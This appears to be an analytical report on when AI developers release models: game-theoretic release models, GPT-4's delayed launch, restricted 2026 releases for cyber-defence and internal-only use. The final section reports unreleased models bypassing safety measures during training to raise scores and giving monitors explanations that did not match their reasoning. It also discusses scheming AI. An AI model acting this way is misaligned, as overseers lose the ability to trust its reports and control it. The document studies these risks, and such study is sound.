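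"Too late" here refers only to the companies' profits. In the free-riding example, an early release benefits society only if the harm from a disaster is less than about 2.3 times the value of a safe model to companies and customers together in one period. Choi and colleagues conclude that, if the potential harm is large and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither company releases first. Free-riding would then accidentally protect the public, and a policy that encouraged companies to stop waiting for each other would do harm.

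### How much depends on the assumptions

The two-period model assumes that an unsafe product's faults become apparent in the first period. Some faults do appear quickly, such as instructions for a crime that any user can extract. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances, or harm that builds up slowly, may not. Suppose that an unsafe product causes a disaster in the first period only half of the time. If Alder releases its product and nothing happens, the chance that the product is unsafe falls from 40% to 25%, rather than to zero. Birch then learns much less from watching, and Alder may keep selling a dangerous product because it believes the product has proved safe.

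Being able to withdraw a model matters even more. If Alder had no rival and could not withdraw an unsafe model, it would lose 0.2 in each period by releasing at once, a total loss of 0.4 instead of a gain of 0.4. It would test first if the tests caught more than a quarter of unsafe models, and otherwise it would never release. The case for releasing a model as an experiment therefore depends on being able to withdraw it. Withdrawal is realistic for many faults in a hosted service, but not for downloadable weights or for a disaster that is over before anyone can react.

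*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes nearly the opposite assumptions. In its model, premature deployment can cause a catastrophe for everyone, and safety improves with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. An AI deployed without any safety research will almost certainly not pursue the aims its developers intended. Under those conditions, nobody would release a system just to see what happened. The two-period model seems to describe ordinary products better, while this one seems better suited to systems that could escape their developers' control.

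In the two-period model, by contrast, time does not make a technology safer. If tests reveal a fault, the company drops the technology rather than repairing it. In practice, developers fix many of the faults they find. Adding repairs to the model would not automatically favour waiting, because developers can also make them after release. It would favour waiting if a public failure drove customers away or did harm that a later repair could not undo.

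The race also depends heavily on the assumption that, when both companies release, each bears only half the loss from its own disaster because it has half of the customers. This is reasonable if harm grows with the number of users, but less so if one criminal with access is enough to cause a disaster. If each company bore the full *L*, releasing together would be worth −0.14 instead of 0.26. Even at *k* = 0.95, Alder would then prefer to wait if it expected Birch to release. In equilibrium, one company would still release early but the other would wait, so there would be no race to the bottom.

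Choi and colleagues also check what happens if competition lowers prices as well as dividing the customers. A race is then certain under a wider range of conditions, while the effect on the cases with two equilibria is mixed.

In reality there are more than two developers, they are not equal, and they decide how much to spend on safety as well as when to release. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* studies companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the companies together put more into speed, which raises the risk of disaster if one of them reaches AGI. If the market is large enough, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The two-period model also describes a self-defeating race, but there the cause is early release rather than too little safety work.

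### If waiting makes the model better

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models companies that can choose any release date. It is a preprint that describes itself as "preliminary and incomplete" and has not been peer reviewed. Some of its claims fail when its algebra is checked, but its starting assumption is useful. An AI model becomes better and safer the longer its developer works on it, with diminishing returns, so releasing early means releasing a worse model.

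A company with no rival releases its model when further improvement would no longer make up for the delay in income. A company with a rival must also consider that whoever releases first gets the larger share *k* of the market. In Qi's numerical example, the first mover gets 70% of the market, and time is in arbitrary units. A lone company would release at 2.40, when its model had reached 91% of the highest possible quality. With two companies, the first release comes at 0.38, when the model has reached only 32%. The best release time for society is 2.64, when the harm that a poor model does to others is also taken into account.

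In this example, companies therefore release early almost entirely because of rivalry, and only slightly because they ignore the harm. Qi calculates that even a tax equal to the harm would delay the release only from 0.38 to 0.78. But the result is sensitive to the first mover's share. If that share were 55% instead of 70%, the first release would come at about 1.05, with the model at 65%. A short-lived market lead would matter here as it does in the two-period model.

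Qi says that both companies release together at 0.38, and cites four major launches in November 2025 as confirmation. But a joint release does not follow from the model. At 0.38, a company expects about 0.215 from leading, and the same from letting the other lead and releasing a much better product at 2.40. If both released at 0.38, they would split the market with two poor products and get about 0.153 each. One company should therefore release at 0.38 and the other should wait until 2.40, so the November launches need some other explanation.

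Unequal companies fit this pattern better. In Qi's version with one fast and one slow developer, the fast one releases first. The slow one cannot get ahead, so it either finishes its work properly or drops out.

Qi also finds that more competitors mean earlier releases, and calls this a concentration paradox because it puts competition policy in conflict with safety. The finding depends on an assumption about market shares. With a third company, the first release comes earlier, at about 0.17 instead of 0.38, provided that the leader still gets 70% and the two followers split the rest. But if a third company reduced the leader's share to 50% and each follower had 25%, the first release would come at about 0.47, later than with two companies. The timing depends on the ratio of the leader's share to a follower's, which the number of companies alone doesn't determine.

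Suppose a regulator makes every company wait a fixed time between declaring a model finished and releasing it, and forbids changes to the model in the meantime. Qi's most striking claim is that companies would then declare their models finished sooner to keep their place in the race, so the public would get a worse model on the same date as before. If true, this would be a serious objection to waiting periods.

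But the model does not support this claim. A delay of the same length for every company postpones all income equally, so it shrinks the payoffs of leading and following by the same proportion. The moment at which leading becomes as good as following therefore remains 0.38. The first company would freeze the same model on the same day and sell it later. The preprint's appendix derives this condition but draws a different conclusion from it. Companies would declare their models finished earlier if they could keep improving them during the wait, because only the release date would then matter. In that case, a delay shorter than 0.38 would change neither the release date nor the quality.

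A waiting period could still lower quality for reasons outside the model. If a developer had to launch before a fixed date, perhaps because a large customer was about to choose a supplier, a six-week review would force it to stop work six weeks earlier. Whether the review was worth the lost development time would depend on what faults it found. Qi's main model cannot be used to make this comparison, because nobody learns anything during the delay. Qi accepts that a review could be worthwhile if it filtered out bad AI models.

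### The timing of GPT-4

OpenAI has said publicly that it considered its rivals' speed when deciding when to release a model. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, describes GPT-4's risks and how the company prepared for the launch, and includes a short section on "acceleration risk". OpenAI worried that racing between developers could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It gave this as one reason it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

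OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, and asked how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicising it less than GPT-3. OpenAI launched without the further delay. The system card does not say how large an effect the forecasters expected or why OpenAI decided against waiting. It calls the method "still experimental" and adds that, in OpenAI's recent experience, a quiet launch does little to reduce acceleration when a model offers something new that people can easily use.

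The two-period model leaves out a harm from early release that the forecasters were considering. Alder and Birch already have finished models, so Alder's release can take customers from Birch but cannot make Birch work faster. A launch like GPT-4's, however, can bring new money and new competitors into the field. OpenAI expected the main international effect of GPT-4's launch to be higher demand for competing products in other countries. Most of the resulting harm would fall on people outside the company, and in later rounds of competition, so a company concerned only with profit would give it little weight.

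So the six months of preparation are some, but not very strong, evidence that OpenAI was not concerned only with profit. The work also made GPT-4 a better product, and keeping a new ability quiet for longer protects a company's lead, so a commercial strategist might have recommended the same delay.

The tests before the launch were also far from the perfect tests that make waiting so attractive in the two-period model. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, early access to check whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The group found the versions it tested ineffective at this. But it could not train them further for the task, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*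 quotes the group as calling its own testing "insufficient for many reasons". According to the system card, the group would need to test the final version, and train it for the task, before anyone could judge the risk reliably. Another six months would have left time to do that before the launch.

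## Giving some users a model before others

A developer can give a finished AI model to a chosen group before selling it to everyone. In the two-period model, Alder could only test in private or release to the whole market. A limited release would let Alder earn some money and learn how its AI model behaves when others use it, while most people who might misuse it would still have no access.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

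OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading material, so it published the smaller versions first and the largest last. Selected research partners received the larger versions before the public did. The staged release gave everyone else time to adjust, but OpenAI could not take back a version once people had downloaded it.

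The researcher Toby Shevlane later proposed structured access, in which people use a model through a service that the developer controls, without ever holding a copy. The developer can then refuse some requests, watch for misuse and cut off a user. *The Oracle's Gambit* names both ideas as forerunners of its own proposal. The limited releases of 2026 combined the two by giving chosen users access first, through a developer-controlled service.

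### Three limited releases in 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. The model was very good at finding flaws in software, including flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic argued that the industry needed time to prepare, and the programmer Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

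Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. It also published a 244-page model card, the first it had issued for a model it was not selling, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out.

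The best-known result came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its engineers tried an early version of the model and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release, Firefox 150, while the public still had no access to the model. An earlier scan with the older Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes, according to the Mozilla post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). This was not a controlled comparison. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the second scan had to find flaws that the first had missed.

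Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether Anthropic was exaggerating an ordinary improvement to attract attention. Mozilla's count of 271 bugs is evidence against that, although Mozilla was collaborating with Anthropic and the count doesn't show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of them, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mythos changed how many bugs a team could find quickly, which matters as much to attackers as to defenders.

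By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the public still had to wait for the model because, to the company's knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to stop attackers without also stopping defenders.

Anthropic then turned one model into two products. General customers get Claude Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in fields such as security and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Claude Mythos. The current versions share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a test of scientific research, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards seem to have little effect on ordinary work. The American government also used export controls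 to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that vetted participants in Daybreak, the company's security programme, got access first. In its launch post, OpenAI promised other paying customers access within days. The company staged the release for reasons beyond misuse, and its chief scientist warned that a model can pursue a goal in ways its user never intended (The Straits Times, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). In November, OpenAI added a version of Astra for research on software vulnerabilities (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

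Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to members of its Fairwind Program. Google had started the programme four weeks earlier with an older model and more than 650 partners, including governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies. Flynn (2026) wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that early access would give partners an "adaptation window". According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks applicants' backgrounds, admits only their internal security teams and forbids them to share or resell access. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google also planned to use early testers' feedback to improve Argon's safeguards.

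Thirteen days later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for consumers too in *Gemini 4 Argon*, but Digital Trends reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* that people with free accounts still could not use it.

### A contest over software flaws

Giving defenders a head start is an old idea in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes the details later, by convention after 90 days. *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Christoph Landolt and three colleagues, applies this idea to AI models. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice first, knowing that the others will then choose their best response.

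The developer moves first by choosing a window, the number of weeks for which only defenders have the new model. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides, who then keep using the previous one.

A defender and an attacker then compete for 48 weeks over a few software flaws, and each attempts one step on one flaw per week. The defender must find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it. Users then install the repair gradually over nine weeks. The attacker must find the flaw and turn it into a working attack, or learn how to attack from a repair the defender has already shipped. The chance that a step succeeds depends on the player's AI model. A working attack does one unit of damage per week until users start installing the repair, and less as more of them do.

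A step that succeeds with probability *κ* each week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the attacker has a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and then a 26% chance per week of making it usable. That takes about 3.2 + 3.8 = 7 weeks. The same sum for other combinations of models, for one flaw and leaving aside attacks learned from a repair, gives these averages:

| Who has which model | Attack ready | Repair shipped | Repair fully installed |
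|---|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | week 39 | week 35 | week 44 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | week 7 | week 10 | week 19 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | week 12 | week 10 | week 19 |

Giving both attackers and defenders Mythos Preview instead of GPT-4o brings the complete repair forward by about 25 weeks and the attack forward by about 32. AI speeds up the attackers' steps more than the defenders', and it does not make users install repairs any sooner. The period in which an attack works and some users are still unprotected therefore grows from about 4 weeks to about 12.

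The paper says that the attacker is ready before the defender ships a repair. By its own average rates, this is true of the three Claude models it studies but not of GPT-4o or OpenAI's o4-mini. So the attacker's advantage under equal access depends on how much each new model helps with each step, as well as on the attacker having fewer steps.

Landolt and his colleagues solve the full game with two flaws. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent, but the defender's total loss falls only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22 units. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker stays one generation behind, with Opus 4.6, the loss falls to 9.47. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone doesn't create this gap, because both sides then have Opus 4.6.

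### What limits the window

In the main calculation, the developer loses 0.05 units for each week it holds the model back. The best window after Opus 4.6 is then 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, it saves the defender 3.48 units and the developer loses 1.2, a net gain of 2.28. Keeping the attacker a generation behind for all 48 weeks would save the defender slightly more, about 3.75 units, but the developer would lose 2.4, reducing the net gain to 1.35. Most of the savings come early, while the developer's loss grows by the same amount every week.

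This assumes that the developer counts the defender's losses as its own. If it bore only a quarter of them, the 24-week window would bring it a benefit of 0.87 at a cost of 1.2, so it would rather release to everyone at once. It would have to bear about 35% of the losses for the 24-week window to beat an immediate release, though a shorter window might be worthwhile even at a quarter. As with testing in Choi and colleagues' model, a company that doesn't bear the harm to others won't wait long enough. Landolt and his colleagues accept that a developer might choose a shorter window than is best for society.

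The model leaves out rival developers, who may limit the window more than anything else. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without safeguards. Once one does, attackers catch up, and Anthropic gains little by waiting longer.

### Where the numbers come from

Only one of the main inputs, the nine weeks for installation, comes directly from measurement. Software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known vulnerability across their systems. The cost of delay is not public, so Landolt and his colleagues try a range of values and pick one from the middle, where the choice of window is not obvious.

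The weekly chances of success come from a panel of language models. The procedure imitates the Delphi method, a structured way of combining the judgements of several experts. GPT-5.1 plays all five experts, in different roles such as a defensive specialist, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each expert reads the same test results and developers' reports and estimates how likely each AI model is to complete each step in a week.

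The panel thought Mythos Preview had improved attack more than defence. It raised the chance of turning a flaw into a working attack from 14% to 26%, but the chance of writing a repair only from 24% to 31%.

To see how much the panel's disagreements matter, the researchers drew 150 random sets of values for each new model and solved a simpler version of the game with one flaw.

| New model (previous model) | How often a head start was best | Median window | Fall in attacks |
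|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

Defenders mostly get a shorter head start with newer models, probably because better models let them finish their repairs sooner.

The result is less certain than these percentages suggest. One model played all five roles, so the answers are likely to share its mistakes, and the differences between them show only part of the uncertainty. Errors in the design of the game would also not show up in the draws.

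The length of the window is even less certain. It doubles from 12 to 24 weeks when the game has two flaws instead of one, and real software has thousands. The game's weekly steps are also far too slow for some defenders. A defender with Mythos Preview takes three weeks on average to find one flaw in the game, whereas Mozilla repaired 271 in a single release. The researchers say that their model supports a head start but not any precise duration.

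Other simplifications bias the results in different directions. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes defence look easier than it is. The attacker cares only about doing damage and never about the cost, which exaggerates the harm. All defenders act as one, although in reality only some get the new model. Attackers never get early access, which may be optimistic. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page from a news aggregator, carries an unconfirmed headline that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

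Google's 13 days would be a very short head start in this model. But Google designed Argon to refuse requests that would help with cyberattacks, and some Fairwind members have exclusive access to special security models. Defenders can therefore keep part of their advantage over attackers after the general release, as they do with Mythos and Fable. The model doesn't allow for this, because everyone in it eventually gets the same abilities.

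### Safety and business

Developers explained these releases mainly in terms of safety, but giving a model to a few customers can also be good business.

A company short of computing power may be unable to serve everyone at first. Anthropic has warned investors about this problem in general. Once Glasswing's participants had used up their free credits, it charged them $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million tokens the model produced, compared with $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. The high early price may mean that the model was expensive to run, or that a few large customers would pay a lot for it. But Anthropic also promised $100 million of free use, which it would have had little reason to do if its main problem was a shortage of chips. Google instead set a low introductory price for Argon of $2 and $10, which will later double, according to Business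 Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

Limited release also protects a developer's lead, because vetting users and forbidding them to share access makes it harder for rivals to train models on the new model's answers. However, Anthropic's launch partners included Google, one of its closest rivals. Contracts may have prevented copying, but a company worried mostly about its competitors would be unlikely to give Google early access.

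The programmes can also win customers. Organisations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those without an account to sign up.

Safety explains the first stage better than the later ones, because background checks and limits on which employees may use a model turn away people who would pay. In the later stages, OpenAI excluded users on its free and cheapest plans from Astra, and Google still excludes free users from Argon. The cost of serving free users and the wish to sell subscriptions explain these exclusions better than safety does, because a serious attacker can afford a subscription, even though paying customers may be easier to identify.

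For a short time, then, a developer would do much the same thing whether it was being cautious or seeking profit. Once other customers are ready to pay, it could earn more by selling to them, even though the defenders still need more time.

### Should the public have to wait?

The argument for a delay needs all of these claims to be true:

1. The new model would give attackers substantial help.
2. Defenders with early access will repair important flaws before the delay ends.
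3. Attackers cannot get an equally good model in the meantime.
4. Safeguards cannot yet block harmful uses without blocking too many useful ones.
5. The harm prevented is greater than what everyone else loses by waiting.

There is good evidence that Mythos Preview could help attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. A simulation is easier to attack than a well-defended company, but many real targets are not well defended.

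The evidence on repairs is more mixed. Mozilla had shipped its repairs, but the figure of 10,000 that Glasswing's partners reported in June counts flaws found, whether or not they had been fixed. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing them is now the bottleneck. Until a flaw is repaired, users remain exposed, because an attacker with a similar model may soon find it too.

Early access also reached few of the organisations that might need it. Anthropic had about 200 partners after the June expansion, but expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools. The limited access matters less for widely used software, since a repair to Firefox protects everyone who installs it. But a hospital outside the programme gets no such benefit for its own software.

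Claims about rivals and safeguards can stop being true during a delay. By September, OpenAI was restricting a strong model of its own, and Anthropic had found a way to sell Fable with safeguards. A delay that made sense in April might not have made sense six months later, so a developer should keep checking whether its reasons still hold.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, mainly disputes the last claim. It considers a future in which a company uses its newest AI to do research and build a better one. If the first AI has goals its developers did not intend, it may pass them on to its successor. By the time anyone tests that successor for public release, it may be too late to correct the problem.

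A long delay could then make things worse. Outsiders would not know what the company's AI could do and would be less ready to respond, while the few people with access would gain power over everyone else. The public would also lose useful applications, including help with safety research. The post's author thinks giving access to selected partners solves only part of this, because most of the benefits come from wide use.

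The author had a current example in mind, Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic started using the first version internally on 24 February, about six weeks before Glasswing began, and the public still had no access four months later. The post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, since it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But many attacks are harmful without being catastrophic, and Glasswing's main purpose was to prevent those.

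The post concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It argues that the effect is unclear over roughly one to five years and probably bad in the long term, partly because a series of small releases prepares society better than one large jump. It also suggests that attackers have a greater advantage in biology than in computer security, but that refusing dangerous requests harms defenders less in biology. Refusals may therefore work better for biology, while giving defenders a head start may work better for software.

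The objection seems much stronger against a delay of many months than against one of two weeks. It also depends heavily on what the company does in the meantime. If Anthropic had paused its own use of Mythos while its partners repaired their software, the gap between insiders and the public would not have grown in the same way. The post therefore recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. It warns that liability for harm could instead lead companies to delay releasing a model without slowing their own use of it.

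When a model is nearly able to automate AI research, the author would prefer the company to release it publicly before using it for that research. But rivals could then use the model in their own research or train their systems on its answers, which the post calls plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. A company that hopes to stay ahead by using its best model first would have little reason to accept that drawback.

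## Using a model inside the company before selling it

A developer can use a new model for its own research and sell it at the same time. But serving customers takes up chips that its researchers could use, and some of those customers are rivals. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, predicts that companies will become less willing to accept these drawbacks. A developer's scarcest and most valuable workers are its AI researchers, so the intelligence feedback loop favours whichever company automates their work first. That company may then sell less of its best AI to protect its lead, and may never release some models.

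An invented example shows when keeping a model inside the company first would be more profitable. Suppose a company called Alder has finished a model that would bring in $200 million a week. If Alder sells the model and splits its chips between customers and researchers, the next model will take 20 weeks and then bring in $500 million a week. If Alder keeps the model and gives the researchers all the chips, the next one will be ready sooner.

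Selling the current model earns Alder $4 billion over the 20 weeks. If the extra chips bring the next model forward to week 16, keeping the current one in-house earns only $2 billion, from four weeks of selling its successor. If they bring it forward to week 10, keeping the current one in-house earns $5 billion. The two choices earn the same if the next model arrives at week 12. These figures leave out Alder's head start on the model after that, which is a further reason to hold back, and the customers it might lose to Birch by doing so.

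The chips save more time if AI does most of the research, because more chips then amount to more researchers. People can plan and interpret only so many experiments, so beyond some point more chips hardly help them.

### Will developers keep their best models to themselves?

The argument that they will needs these premises:

1. Using the customers' chips for research would bring the next model forward by a lot.
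2. Selling the new model would help rivals catch up.
3. The company can manage without the new model's income.
4. Rivals will not take its customers in the meantime.
5. The model can keep improving without customers' feedback.

The premise about chips is probably still weak. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR concluded AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Anthropic's researchers use models mainly as assistants, so the number of researchers still limits how much difference extra computing power can make. METR did see signs that this may soon change.

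AI developers want access to their rivals' models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, which OpenAI's staff had been using before the launch of GPT-5. A year later, OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and attributed it partly to people linked to Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026). But a developer can sell a model without selling access to all its capabilities. Xataka notes that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 cover AI development as well as biology and computer security. If such limits work, Anthropic can earn money from a model while giving rivals much less help with their research.

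Anthropic can afford to keep a model back for months, but hardly for years. Its revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $17.5 billion, and its reserves at the end of June would cover more than seven quarters at that rate without any sales. However, its costs are rising fast, and without customers it cannot pay for the computing it has committed to buy.

Competition for customers makes it harder for companies to hold back a model. If Alder and Birch both keep their best models in-house, neither loses customers to the other, but each could win many by selling. The rivalry that makes companies release too early in the two-period model therefore also discourages them from keeping models in-house.

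Customer feedback matters less for a model that does AI research, because the company's own researchers can correct it. They are less likely to discover how it fails in a hospital or a law firm. A company that wants to sell to hospitals and law firms later will need some of them to try its models first.

Together, these points make a delay of weeks or months more plausible than permanent secrecy. That could change once models can do research with little human help. The extra chips would then save much more time, and a company that expected to get far ahead could hope to win back any customers it had lost.

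Companies may also keep models in-house because they are afraid to release them. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* describes an Axios report that staff at both companies have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, many of whom thought the newest models were too powerful to release safely.

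### How far ahead the internal models are

In June 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* reports. By November 2026, Axios' sources were describing unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Both accounts are people's descriptions rather than measurements. Murati was speaking for a company that many people suspected of hiding its best work, and Axios' sources are anonymous.

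The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, citing METR's investigation, that Anthropic had three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. When METR published its findings in early November, the oldest had been inside the company for three to four months.

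That is not long by past standards. OpenAI spent six months preparing GPT-4 for release, and METR also found an Anthropic model from 2022 that had never gone on sale. The gap has not clearly grown when measured in months.

The capability gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they sell may have grown. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, which estimates how much more the staff of AI companies know than outsiders do, points out that two months of information could mean far more when progress is fast. If progress is now twice as fast, a model held back for three months is as far ahead as one held back for six months used to be.

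Epoch AI combined several tests of computer-security skills into one index. On that index, the restricted Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The difference between the two models was four or five months of ordinary progress in this one field. Epoch AI also found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was much weaker than the version that partners received in April, so any estimate of the gap depends on which internal version it uses.

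People who think the gap is growing point to how including internal models changes the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Thezvi says the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the acceleration is plain once internal models are included. (RSI, recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better versions of itself without human help.) Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 put the company's recent progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer, unreleased models. But METR's error range is 1.5 to 2.8, so the change from 1.7 to 1.9 is weak evidence of a growing gap.

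### How much of the research AI does

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, describes how AI's part in the company's work has grown in stages. Staff first wrote all the code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August.

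Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and they could have misjudged the importance of their own work. People still supervised Claude on the work it "led". The figure also measures the share of work Claude led, not how fast the work was done. If Claude leads the easy quarter of a project while everyone waits for the hard part, the project finishes no sooner.

Earlier in the year, there was little sign that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Mythos Preview was better than the previous trend predicted, but in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people who made those advances had used older, weaker models and said the models had not helped significantly. Their experience could not show what Mythos itself would contribute later. The writer Ramez Naam argued that Mythos was above Anthropic's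 own trend but was not an acceleration once other companies' models were included. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added that the jump could be a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in the computing used for training.

METR reported in November that Anthropic's models improved at a fairly steady rate on an index of test scores between March 2024 and October 2025, and have improved 1.9 times as fast since then. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes simply add up, the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

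In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is far more than a doubling. Both figures could be roughly right. Suppose writing code takes up 60% of a project, AI makes this part 12 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 5% + 40% = 45% of the original time, so it finishes only 2.2 times as fast. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and because individual productivity gains differ from the gain for the whole company.

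METR had raised a similar objection in May to Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey in its argument about the dangers of automated research. METR (2026) found the report's conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. It also thought the argument didn't account for how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of the work.

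METR's own estimate also has weaknesses, several of which Infobae lists. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

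Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the cuts made them harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but they get stronger as AI contributes more to research, so outsiders may learn less as the subject becomes more important.

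### What can go wrong before release

A powerful AI model can harm people outside the company before the company has sold it to anyone. METR argued in January 2025 that tests before public release suit AI only if its dangers come mainly from customers. Crash tests suit cars because their main danger does come from the people driving them.

A thief can copy a model as soon as its weights exist, even if nobody is using it. METR therefore wants developers to secure their current models before they train more powerful ones.

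Employees may also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that the version they use may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the one sold to customers. A company that tests only the version it sells may therefore learn little about what an insider could do.

Apollo Research is especially worried about "scheming" AI, which secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company might unknowingly use such a system to automate its research, perhaps including its safety research, and the system could gain more access and computing power through that work. METR adds that an AI could cause harm even during training, before any employee uses it for ordinary work.

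Axios has reported some evidence of related behaviour. Its sources said that some unreleased models bypassed safety measures during training to get higher scores, and that some gave explanations that satisfied their human monitors but did not match their actual reasoning. Axios also linked unreleased models to the break-in at Hugging Face. This behaviour falls short of the scheming that Apollo Research describes, in which a model pursues a hidden plan over months, but it does show that models can get around controls before a company sells them.

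The concern about concentrated power is more speculative. If AI research speeds up greatly inside one company, a few people could gain economic and political power before governments or the public notice. Apollo Research thinks this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly. This has not happened, but a rule that applies only when a model is released would give no warning if it did.

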